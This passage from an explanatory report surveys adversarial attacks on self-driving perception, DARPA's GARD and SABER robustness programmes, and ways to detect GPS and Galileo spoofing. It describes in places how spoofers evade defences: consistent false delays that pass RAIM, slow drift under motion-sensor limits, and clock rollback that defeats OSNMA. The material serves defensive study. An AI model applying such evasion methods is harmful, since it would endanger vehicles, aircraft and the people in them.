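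One possible defence is to compare the car's estimated position with the lane markings its camera detects. Shen and colleagues suggested this after finding that Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its camera, and *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) developed the idea further. But a car that detects the attack still has to stop safely without knowing exactly where it is. Relying on lidar instead would not fully solve the problem, because lidar-based localisation can also be spoofed, as *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) showed.

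### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Tests of traffic-sign recognition provide the best evidence that laboratory attacks often fail on commercial cars. An early study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported consistent success against one commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States.

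The researchers chose three published methods for hiding signs, including one from Eykholt's group, because each had already worked on models it was not designed for. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns to fool two public detectors, then stuck the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Not every car recognises both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, and they ran each one three times.

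The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, and the car displayed the correct sign every time in the rest. Both successes involved the same car and the stop sign, but the patterns were made by different methods. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on other models. One method had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car but failed on all four cars in this test.

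The cars' memory may explain part of the difference. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once.

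If an attack has the same chance x of succeeding in each of m independent stretches of the approach, then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x at 50% and five stretches, the chance is about 3% for hiding a sign and about 97% for creating a false one. Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to new measurements of the older attacks. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the method from Eykholt's group hid a stop sign in only 56.8% of frames on average, and its estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6%. For another method, the estimated chance on unfamiliar models was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating one. The team did not test false signs on the commercial cars, so the higher figure remains an estimate.

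Memory of stop signs can't be the whole explanation, because all six attacks failed on the one car without it and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. The detectors in these cars probably also differ from the public ones in ways that stop the patterns from working.

The tests took place in sunshine on the roof of a car park at 5 mph, and the team judged success by the dashboard display. They did not measure whether a car would have driven through a junction. A driver can still see an altered stop sign, and a robotaxi may have the sign on its map. The team also ran each combination only three times, and a pattern that works just 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs about one time in 20.

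### Newer driving models

All of this evidence concerns systems with separate stages, not newer ones in which one model does most of the driving. *AD²* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied how the newer systems respond to attacks when each decision changes what the vehicle sees next. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested this on two versions of a driving model that explains its decisions in words. Attacks on the planned path succeeded 72% of the time on the earlier version and 48% on the later one.

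Patches meant for the physical world did much less damage in *Off the Rails* (2026), which tested them on recorded drives. They reduced one model's performance by at most 3.3%, although direct changes to its input files degraded it substantially. In a closer look at one drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions, and the car never left the road or entered the wrong lane.

### Choosing the place and trying again

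Attackers can choose when and where to act, so a low average success rate is less reassuring than it would be if attacks happened at random. Only 14% of the ten-second windows in Shen's recording allowed an error of more than 2 metres. But if the windows were independent, an attacker who followed the car for two minutes would have an 84% chance of meeting at least one that did. In FusionRipper's first stage, the attacker waits for such a window.

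The 6.67% average success rate in the traffic-sign tests overstates the risk for most of the commercial cars and greatly understates it for one. Two combinations of car and sign pattern worked in every run, and the rest never did. If each attempt had instead had an independent 6.67% chance, ten attempts would have given an attacker a 50% chance of at least one success. Someone who rented the vulnerable model and tried all six stop-sign patterns would have found two that worked. With any of the other three cars, they would have found none, and repeating the tests might not have helped.

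An attacker who does not care which car is affected also gets many chances to succeed, because a sticker can stay on a sign while thousands of cars pass. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that errors such as a missed sign or a wrong prediction cause a crash or hard braking only in particular traffic situations. Ordinary faults will seldom coincide with those situations, but an attacker can pick a junction where such situations are common.

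Repeated attempts also carry risks for the attacker. A GPS spoofer has to stay near the victim while transmitting illegally, and a fleet operator might notice several cars drifting in the same way during rehearsals. Researchers have not measured how often real attackers would accept those risks, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, regards the operational risk as largely unknown.

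## What did DARPA's GARD programme attempt and achieve?

Through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme, DARPA paid universities and companies to make machine-learning models harder to fool. DARPA invited proposals on 12 February 2019 (some press reports wrongly date the programme to 2022) and planned 48 months of work. GARD wound down in 2024. It produced public testing tools and at least one defence that did well against adversarial patches in its developers' own tests, but no general solution.

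### What DARPA asked for

By 2019 researchers had published dozens of attacks and defences, and new attacks kept defeating the defences. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA said that most defences worked only against particular attacks and that nobody had a full theory of why models were vulnerable. It asked for such a theory, defences against broad classes of attack, and a testbed with realistic scenarios.

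The teams building defences had to protect models that process still images and models that process either sound or video. The first phase lasted 12 months and dealt with one sensor at a time. The second lasted 18 months and added several sensors of the same kind, such as two cameras. The third also lasted 18 months and combined different kinds, such as a camera and a depth sensor. At least one test in each phase had to involve the physical world. To keep teams from evaluating their own work, no organisation could both build defences and run the testbed.

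DARPA excluded general robustness to noise from GARD, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never arise by chance. It also excluded methods that only detect attacks, because a car that detects an attack on its camera still has to work out what is in front of it.

Teams also had to use published attacks, including any that appeared while the programme was running, and could not invent new ones. A defence could therefore do well in GARD and fail against an attack published a year later.

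### Adversarial training

DARPA planned to compare each new defence with an established one, and gave adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, as its example. Ordinary training reduces a model's average loss on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the average loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make:

minimise over the weights: the average of [the maximum of L(x + δ, y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε]

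The software can't find the exact maximum, so it approximates it by attacking the model during training. For each batch of images, it runs the repeated small-step attack against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels. Each adjustment changes the model, so the next batch needs a new attack. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

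The linear stop-sign model from the section on adversarial examples shows how this can help. The attack altered 1,000 inputs, each lowering the score by 0.001, which together took it from 0.5 to −0.5. Suppose training produces a model that still scores 0.5 but uses only the 400 most informative inputs, with weights of the same size. The attacker can now lower the score by only 400 × 0.001 = 0.4, to 0.1, so the label stays correct. But the model no longer uses the 600 less informative inputs, which may have helped it classify ordinary images.

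Adversarial training is meant to resist any attack that stays within the limit ε, whichever algorithm produced it. It offers much less protection against stickers and other patches, which make changes far larger than ε.

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) tested adversarial training on an object detector in *Segment and Complete*, a paper funded by GARD. The training, on a large collection of everyday photographs called COCO, took about 13 days on ten graphics processors. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which falls when it misses objects or reports false ones. Adversarial training reduced the score on ordinary images from 49.0% to 40.2%. On images with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, it raised the score only from 14.4% to 18.6%.

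### How DARPA scored a defence

DARPA's two main scores use four measurements of accuracy:

- N is the accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- P is the accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is the accuracy under attack with the baseline defence.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares that recovery with the baseline's:

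DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.10. The baseline defence brings it back to 0.40 and the new defence brings it back to 0.72. The DFOM is 0.62 / 0.80 = 0.775, and the DIBD is 0.62 / 0.30 = 2.07. DARPA wanted both scores to exceed these targets:

| Type of data | Phase 1 (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 2 (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 3 (DFOM / DIBD) |
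|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

The defence in the example meets the phase 2 goal for images but misses both parts of the phase 3 goal.

No defence could have met the phase 3 goal in this example. If b is the share of the lost accuracy that the baseline recovers, (B − P) / (N − P), then DIBD equals DFOM / b. A defence that recovers everything has a DFOM of 1, so the highest possible DIBD is 1 / b. A DIBD of 3 is therefore impossible if the baseline recovers more than a third of the loss. Here b is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, so even a perfect defence would score only 2.67. For sound and video, a DIBD of 100 is possible only if the baseline recovers less than 1% of the loss.

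Neither score measures the harm a defence does when there is no attack. Adversarial training lowered the COCO detector's performance on ordinary images by almost nine points, a loss that its DFOM would not reflect. DARPA also planned to consider other measures, including false alarms, computing time and energy use.

The pass mark was also ambiguous. DARPA wanted the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of results from random samples of inputs. That could mean that nine samples in ten had to reach the target, or that only the best one in ten had to.

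### The testing tools

GARD's main testbed is Armory, software that runs a chosen attack against a chosen defence under set conditions, so that other researchers can repeat the test. DARPA (2021) released it publicly in December 2021 with several other resources. One was the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that Armory relies on and that began outside GARD. Google Research contributed a set of defences known to be broken, so that researchers could practise finding the flaws. Bruce Draper, who then ran GARD, compared this openness to that of cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them.

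The baseline results in Armory's *Scenarios* show that even a perfect defence could miss the phase 3 goal for DIBD. Most of the baseline defences it lists are forms of compression, such as saving an image as a JPEG, which blurs fine detail. In one test on overhead images, an attack cut accuracy from 93% to 6% and compression brought it back to 40%. This recovered 39% of the lost accuracy, so a perfect defence would have had a DIBD of about 2.6, below the goal.

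In a video test, an adversarial border covering a tenth of each frame reduced accuracy from 92% to zero, and compression recovered only three percentage points. Even then, a perfect defence would have scored only about 31 against a target of 100. With a larger border, compression recovered nothing, so the formula would divide by zero and give no score. DARPA is very unlikely to have applied its targets mechanically to results like these.

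Another resource, the APRICOT dataset, contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in real surroundings. The patches are designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there. The photographs let every team test against the same physical attacks, but an attacker cannot redesign the photographed patches after seeing the defence. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) adds that not every object in the photographs has a label and that some patches do not work on some models.

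### Simulated driving

To get around these limits, Liu, Singh and colleagues, from Intel and the research organisation MITRE, built a tool for collecting images from the driving simulator CARLA. The tool places a green rectangle in a street scene, and the attacker's pattern then replaces the green. The simulator can give the pattern the same shadows and lighting as the rest of the scene, and a researcher can change the weather or camera angle and run the scene again.

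The tool exposed weaknesses that tests on a fixed set of photographs would have missed. One defence removed a patch from a video by masking out the static background, but it largely failed when the camera moved slightly. Another, trained on low-resolution images, looked for unusual colours and fine detail. In high-resolution scenes, it marked the wrong location for the patch or flagged harmless areas.

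Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* lists results for undefended detectors on 20 street-level and 15 overhead images from GARD's simulated scenes. The results are for the stronger of the two attacks tested.

| Scene and sensors | mAP, no attack | mAP, with patch | False objects per image, no attack | False objects per image, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, camera | 0.79 | 0.38 | 4.1 | 42.6 |
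| Street, camera and depth | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 22.6 |
| Overhead, camera | 0.60 | 0.04 | 3.6 | 54.1 |
| Overhead, camera and depth | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.8 | 15.8 |

The choice of attack made a large difference. On the same street images, the weaker attack lowered the camera-only score from 0.79 to 0.72, so a team that tested only that attack would have thought the detector fairly safe.

A depth sensor helped most when the attacker could not interfere with it. In an earlier version of the street test, the attacker could change only the colour image. A medium-sized patch halved the camera-only detector's score, from 0.48 to 0.24, but the score of the detector with depth data fell only from 0.58 to 0.56. There were only ten images for each patch size. The later test let the attacker alter depth and also used a stronger attack, so the two versions are not directly comparable.

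Compression sometimes made results worse. In Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, which test software that follows several objects through a video, the weaker attack lowered a combined tracking score from 0.55 to 0.48. With compression, the score was 0.34 under the same attack and 0.42 with no attack.

GARD's seventh evaluation pasted the patches into finished images instead of having the simulator draw them. Xu and colleagues, whose faint street-art patterns were described earlier, recreated its scenes and had the simulator draw the patches. A conventional attack, with no limit on how visible the patch could be, lowered the detection score only from 43.3% to 38.7%. Their own method, which accounts for the simulator's distortions, lowered it to zero. Pasting in patches can therefore overstate the strength of a conventional attack, but realistic rendering is not in itself a defence against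 a better one.

### A patch defence measured against the goals

The defence in *Segment and Complete*, known as SAC, finds a patch and blacks it out before the image reaches the detector. First, a neural network marks every pixel that seems to belong to a patch. Because an attacker may design the patch to make the network miss part of it, a second step fills in the gaps by blacking out every square that roughly matches the marked pixels. If the first step's errors are small enough, this is guaranteed to cover all of a square patch, provided the patch is one of the sizes the software checks.

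Liu, Levine and colleagues also trained the first network against patches designed to evade it, which improved the results more than filling in the gaps did. With a 100-pixel patch on COCO images, the mAP was 18.7% with the basic network, 40.5% after the extra training, and 44.0% when the gaps were also filled in.

These figures come from adaptive attacks, which are much harder to defend against because the attacker knows the defence and designs the patch to defeat both it and the detector. JPEG compression gave an mAP of 37.2% against an attacker who ignored the defence, but only 18.0% against an adaptive one. SAC's mAP fell only from 45.0% to 44.0%.

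GARD's scores can be calculated from these results by using mAP in place of accuracy. N is 49.0, P is 14.4, B (adversarial training) is 18.6 and M is 44.0, so the DFOM is 0.86 and the DIBD is about 7. Across all six combinations of dataset and patch size, the DFOM ranges from 0.75 to 0.86 and the DIBD from about 4 to 11. On these averages, SAC met the phase 2 goal for images all six times but never reached the DFOM of 0.95 required in phase 3. The DIBD is high partly because adversarial training does little against patches.

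These are not official scores, and the developers designed the attacks on their own defence. There is also little evidence from physical attacks. On APRICOT photographs, SAC cut the patches' success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 successes to 3 in 138 photographs. The patches had been designed for other detectors and seldom worked even without a defence.

No team's final GARD scores appear to be public. Intel Labs and Georgia Tech have released the code for the defences they submitted, and Armory's documentation gives results for the baselines. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether any team met the phase 3 goals.

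### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer, whereas testing can show only that the attacks tried so far have failed.

In 2020, Levine and Feizi published a way to certify an image classifier against patches by taking a vote. In an image 200 pixels wide, the classifier labels one 20-pixel-wide vertical strip at a time, starting from each of the 200 possible positions and wrapping around at the edge. Each label counts as one vote. A patch 30 pixels wide can touch at most 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 strips. If there are 160 votes for "stop sign" and 40 for "speed limit", an attacker who changes all 49 votes still loses by 111 to 89. The proof holds whatever the patch looks like, but the classifier may be less accurate because it bases each vote on only a narrow strip.

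Certifying an object detector is harder, because it has to find an unknown number of objects and locate each one. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes certified detection as rare. One such defence, ObjectSeeker, fails against several patches or one large patch. Another approach, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. It can take thousands of runs per frame, too many for a moving vehicle, and its guarantee covers only small changes of the kind limited by ε.

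### Where robustness stands in 2025 and 2026

Patch defences still tend to fail on images unlike those their designers used. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested two leading defences, PAD and NAPGuard. Both did well on the pedestrian photographs used to train them. On high-resolution driving images, PAD often missed the patch or mistook buildings for one. NAPGuard's score for locating patches on those images fell by 50% on a lenient measure and 80% on a strict one. Liu, Singh and colleagues had found the same weakness in a different defence three years earlier.

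Attackers can also change the style of the patch. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), a retrained version of SAC removed noisy-looking patches from simulated driving scenes perfectly but failed to detect a mosaic patch that resembled camouflage. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) fooled several detectors they were not designed for.

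Researchers have tested defences in different ways, so it is hard to say which is best. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found earlier evaluations inconsistent and incomplete, and built a common benchmark of 11 defences and 13 patch attacks.

Researchers have made progress on narrower tasks. Wang, Lau and colleagues trained a detector to find cars from above even when an attacker has put a patch on the roof. They blacked out the backgrounds of some training images and placed random patches on the cars, so that the detector would learn to use the car itself. The training needed fewer than 1,000 labelled images. Under attack, the detector's confidence that a car was present was up to 0.32 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than with the best earlier defences. The improvement carried over to printed patches. The main tests used a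 fixed camera over a street, a much simpler setting than driving.

Small changes spread across a whole image remain a problem too. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no computationally efficient defence was in wide use, and that effective defences typically require at least ten times as much computation to train or run a model. According to Wang, Lau and colleagues, adversarial training can also lower accuracy on ordinary images by up to 20%.

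A recent test of adversarial training, the method GARD used as its example baseline, involved a model that detects AI-generated images rather than a vehicle. *ARMOR++* (2026), which is an attack despite the similar name, fooled an adversarially trained deepfake detector 19.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a standard attack. The attacker had no access to the model and did not adapt the attack to the defence, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

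### From GARD to the Pentagon

In March 2024 Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, announced that the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which spreads AI through the armed forces. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Turek called the programme's defences state of the art but did not specify which of them the office had received.

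The transfer of the testing software is better documented. Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy* explains that the company copied GARD's version of Armory in 2023 and rebuilt it for JATIC, a CDAO project. The new version was due to replace the original publicly by the end of that year. This gave the Pentagon a way to test models for weaknesses, which is useful even if no available defence can fix them.

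### SABER: attacking real vehicles

GARD defended models, but DARPA's next programme attacks complete machines. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced the programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in March 2025. SABER pays for a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses, to target self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. GARD had excluded attacks on military systems and barred its teams from inventing new attacks, whereas both are central to SABER.

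The reason, according to DARPA's *SABER* page, is that nobody has practically demonstrated attacks in operational settings, and researchers usually test them in simulations or under well-controlled physical conditions. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the flow of data or the radio links, and could combine these methods.

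SABER is planned to last 24 months. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, nine months with drones, and a final stage for writing up the lessons. The teams attack on site, using physical changes to the scene, adversarial examples, hacking and electronic warfare. In answers to bidders, DARPA (2025) ruled out language models as targets, so SABER will probably not test the newer robots that can mistake a written sign for an instruction.

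BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. The award notice is dated 1 February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

No SABER results appear to be public. If the 24 months began with BAE's contract, the ground-vehicle exercises will run until about March 2027 and the drone exercises until the end of that year. DARPA told bidders they could probably do a good amount of unclassified research between exercises, which suggests that the exercises are classified and the most useful results may stay secret.

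## How can a receiver recognise counterfeit satellite signals?

A spoofer can copy the content of a civil GPS signal exactly, so the receiver has to check something harder to copy, such as the signal's strength and direction, its agreement with other sensors, or a code that only the real operator could have produced.

### Power, peak shape and clock

The simplest checks need only the receiver itself. Counterfeit signals and jammers both add radio power at the antenna. To tell them apart, a receiver can compare the total power with the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how clearly a satellite's signal stands out. A jammer that raises the noise fourfold should cut the ratio to a quarter of its usual value. If the ratio falls only to 80% of its usual value, something, probably a spoofer, has also strengthened the signal.

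Kriezis, Chen and colleagues tried this at Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where the authorities deliberately jam and spoof satellite navigation (*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*, 2025). They designed their system for fixed monitoring stations at places such as airports, using receivers that cost under $400 each. The receivers flagged interference at least 99.5% of the time it was present. They also flagged interference 0.1% to 0.8% of the time between tests, mostly because they reacted late when jamming started or stopped.

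The receivers were much worse at recognising spoofing as spoofing. The test signals were replays of genuine ones, and the check labelled them correctly only 53% to 67% of the time even when it used the steadiest signals available, those from SBAS satellites. These satellites stay above a fixed point on the equator and broadcast corrections to GPS. With ordinary GPS satellites, whose signal strength varies as they cross the sky, the check was correct 0% to 3% of the time. It nearly always reported jamming instead. One receiver also labelled two kinds of jamming as spoofing about half the time.

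Some of the missed spoofing was harmless because the receiver never locked on to the counterfeit signals in two of the seven spoofing scenarios. Kriezis and colleagues explain that a receiver usually keeps following the genuine signal unless the spoofer overpowers that signal, jams it first or uses a slow carry-off attack.

A carry-off attack leaves a different trace. As the receiver slides its copy of the code past a clean signal, the quality of the match rises and falls in a symmetrical peak. While a counterfeit moves away from the genuine signal, their peaks overlap and the combined peak becomes wider or lopsided. Reflections from buildings distort the peak in much the same way, so a strict limit on distortion would cause false alarms in cities. Once the peaks have separated, the one the receiver is following looks normal again. The genuine peak is often still there, but finding it takes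 extra correlators, the circuits that compare the incoming signal with the code. Cheap off-the-shelf receivers would need modification to search for it.

The receiver can also monitor its clock error, which it calculates along with its position. A cheap clock may gain a microsecond every second, but it does so steadily, so the receiver can predict the next value. A replayed signal that arrives two microseconds late makes the clock error jump by two microseconds. A spoofer can avoid such a jump by first aligning the counterfeit signals with the real ones and then shifting them slowly.

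### The direction of the signals

Genuine signals come from all over the sky, while a spoofer usually transmits all its counterfeits from one antenna. Suppose a vehicle has two antennas a metre apart. A signal from a satellite low on the horizon, in line with the antennas, reaches one of them 3.3 nanoseconds before the other. A signal from directly overhead reaches both at once. If all the signals show the same time difference, they all come from the same direction. This check also works against replayed signals. To defeat it, an attacker would need several coordinated transmitters in different places.

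A moving vehicle can make a rougher version of this check with one antenna, because antennas are more sensitive in some directions than in others. When an aircraft banks, signals from satellites on one side should strengthen while others weaken, but counterfeits from a single transmitter strengthen or weaken together. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) proposes such a method, which needs no new hardware.

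A group of drones can check for counterfeit signals by comparing readings across the formation. In simulations for *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026), the statistical evidence of a nearby transmitter grew about 123-fold when the swarm widened from 90 to 300 metres. This evidence fell with the square of the transmitter's distance, so a distant spoofer is harder to detect.

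Controlled-reception pattern antennas (CRPAs) can block a signal as well as detect its direction. They combine the outputs of several small antennas so that signals from a chosen direction cancel out. Until recently the United States restricted their sale as munitions, but Hansen and Skalski (2026), in *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise*, report that the government has taken the technology off its munitions list and opened a "fast-lane" for civil use. These antennas still pose a problem for aviation because changing the reception pattern can also disturb the genuine signals. Murphy (2026), a Boeing engineer, says in the presentation *GNSS RFI* that protecting the integrity of the position while such an antenna is active is a major issue.

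### RAIM and the consistent lie

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM, checks the satellites against one another. The straight road from the section on GPS spoofing shows how. It had one satellite far beyond each end, and now a third is directly overhead. Let west, east and overhead be the amounts by which each measured distance exceeds the true distance from the middle of the road. As before, x is the receiver's distance east of the middle and e is its clock error in metres:

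west = x + e

east = −x + e

overhead = e

Moving a short way along the road hardly changes the distance to the overhead satellite, so x does not appear in the last line. There are three measurements and only two unknowns, which leaves one relation that must hold wherever the receiver is:

west + east − 2 × overhead = 0

Suppose the receiver is in the middle of the road with a perfect clock, so all three values should be zero. If a fault in the western satellite adds 300 metres, the left side of the relation becomes 300 and RAIM raises an alarm. A spoofer who wants to shift the position 300 metres east adds 300 metres to the western distance and subtracts 300 from the eastern one. The left side is then 300 − 300 − 0 = 0. The receiver calculates a position 300 metres from the true one, and the residuals, the differences between the measured distances and those implied by the calculated position,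 are all zero.

A real receiver has four unknowns, so it needs five satellites to detect a fault and six to work out which satellite to drop. RAIM's designers generally assumed that only one satellite would be faulty at a time. That is reasonable for satellites, which fail independently, but a spoofer can calculate all the false delays from a single false position, so they agree with one another. RAIM can still catch a clumsy attack in which the receiver tracks a mixture of real and counterfeit signals. But if most of them are counterfeit, it could drop the genuine ones as outliers.

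Forgers can make their signals agree very closely. In *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) forged signals for four places at a height of 1,000 metres, and the receiver always calculated a height within 8 metres of that. When they forged signals on two frequencies at once, the average positions from the two differed by only 0.82 metres, so comparing frequencies would not have revealed the attack either.

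### Comparing GPS with motion sensors

A radio spoofer cannot directly change what a speedometer or gyroscope measures. Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN*, trained a neural network to predict a car's movement from those two sensors and compared the prediction with GPS. On ordinary drives the prediction and GPS never differed by more than 1.79 metres, so the team used that as a fixed limit. But a spoofer who shifts the GPS position by 1.41 metres at each step stays under the limit, and after about a hundred steps the position is some 140 metres off.

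To catch this, they added a second limit that follows the typical size of recent errors. In tests with simulated attacks added to recordings of real drives, the system classified 98.4% of readings correctly for the attack in small steps, and between 98.6% and 99.96% for larger ones. These figures count clean and falsified readings together, so they don't show how often the system raises false alarms. Even a low rate can be a nuisance in traffic. If one clean reading in a hundred set off an alarm and the car checked every second, the driver would get a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

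A spoofer can always escape this check by shifting the false position more slowly than the motion sensors drift. An airliner's inertial system drifts by roughly a nautical mile an hour, or about 0.5 metres a second. Bhatti and Humphreys first pushed the yacht off course at that speed without triggering their detector. The comparison also fails if false GPS data has already affected the other sensor's estimate. Some aircraft inertial systems take regular updates from GPS, and *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* describes how false positions can corrupt them. A separate inertial estimate that never uses GPS avoids this, although its error keeps growing.

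### Galileo's authenticated messages

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver verify that the navigation data, such as a satellite's orbit and clock corrections, came from Galileo. It relies on a chain of secret keys. The operator starts with a random key and repeatedly applies a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse:

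key i = hash(key i+1)

The last key the operator computes is the root key, which it signs and publishes. The satellites then release the other keys in the opposite order, so anyone can trace a new key back to the root, but nobody can work out the next one. Wang and colleagues set out the process, which for the most common type of tag takes three periods of 30 seconds:

1. The satellite broadcasts its navigation data.
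2. It broadcasts a tag, a short code computed from those data and a key that is still secret.
3. It releases the key.
4. The receiver hashes the key repeatedly until it reaches the root key, whose signature it has already checked. It then uses the key to compute the tag itself. If the result matches the tag it received, the data are authentic.

The tags in their tests were 40 bits long, so a forger would guess one correctly about once in a trillion attempts. Once a key is public, however, anyone can use it to make a valid tag. The receiver must therefore be sure that the data and tag arrived before the key was released, which requires a rough idea of the time from a source other than the signal. It compares its own clock with the time in the Galileo message and does not authenticate the data if they differ by more than a set limit, usually 30 seconds or less.

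The EU declared OSNMA operational on 24 July 2025. According to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026), it covers almost the whole world, and many receivers need only new software to use it. Receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine messages from altered ones at Jammertest, though ESA gives no detection rate. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) says that the service neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming, and that a future version will also authenticate GPS navigation data.

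### Why replayed signals can still pass

OSNMA authenticates a message's content but not its arrival time. In a replay attack the data, tags and keys are genuine, so the receiver can accept them if the delay stays within the limit. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration of this on an OSNMA receiver. An attacker near the victim could also copy the current message and change only the timing of each signal.

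Whether a receiver detects longer delays depends on its own clock. In one baseline test, a commercial receiver rejected signals replayed more than 30 seconds late. The team then set its clock back to match the recording, and it authenticated signals that were 150 seconds old. Another receiver accepted signals more than two days old. Once the clock is set back, an attacker can also use keys that have since become public to make valid tags for invented data. The team used this method to make a receiver report authenticated positions of their choosing.

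The attack is harder than ordinary spoofing because the attacker has to change the receiver's clock as well as transmit signals. In the team's tests, it worked reliably only up to four metres away, though stronger equipment would reach farther. Receivers are most at risk if they get the time from an unprotected network server or accept commands to reset the clock without checking who sent them. Wang and colleagues recommend authenticated time sources and rejecting implausible jumps backwards. A receiver that relies on its internal clock can use a tighter limit, but then needs more frequent corrections. With a limit of 15 seconds and a clock that drifts by one second a day, it would need correcting every 15 days.

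### Authenticating the signal itself

Galileo's next service protects the ranging code, which the receiver uses to measure the delay. The satellites broadcast an encrypted code that a spoofer cannot generate. The operator supplies pieces of that code, encrypted again with OSNMA keys that the satellites have not yet released (European GNSS Service Centre, *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, 2025). The receiver records the signal, waits for the key, decrypts the matching piece and checks that the recording contains it.

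On 16 September 2026, receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used this service to calculate a position from real satellites for the first time, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*. Five satellites took part for two hours. The operators plan to validate the service in 2027 before declaring it operational.

The American scheme, Chimera, hides small marks in the ranging code of a public signal. A secret key determines the marks' positions and contents, and the operator releases the key afterwards. The signal is weaker than the background noise, so a spoofer with an ordinary antenna cannot read the marks in time to copy them. *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026) describes two versions. The slow one sends key information in the navigation message every few minutes,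 and the fast one sends keys over a network every few seconds.

GPS does not yet offer civil users any such service. The US Space Force launched NTS-3, the satellite carrying the Chimera experiment, in August 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Space Force launches satellite to explore new GPS technology*). Launch delays had already reduced the experiment's near-term influence on new GPS satellites. A year after the launch, Cole and Shah still described an adaptation of Chimera as a proposal for a future service. The Department of Transportation plans to authenticate data and ranging on the newer civil signals, and existing navigation data through a separate channel.

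An attacker can rebroadcast the whole signal with a delay even if its ranging code is authenticated, so receivers will still need to check their clocks and the direction the signal comes from.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and signal strength | Jamming; counterfeits that are too strong | Counterfeits of a plausible strength | Mainly software and calibration |
| Shape of the correlation peak | Carry-off attacks while the signals overlap | Counterfeits that have moved clear of the real signal | Extra correlators; false alarms from reflections |
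| Clock jumps | Sudden spoofing and many replays | Slow spoofing that starts in alignment | Little, but works better with a steady clock |
| Direction of arrival | Counterfeits and replays from one transmitter | Several coordinated transmitters | Extra antennas and processing |
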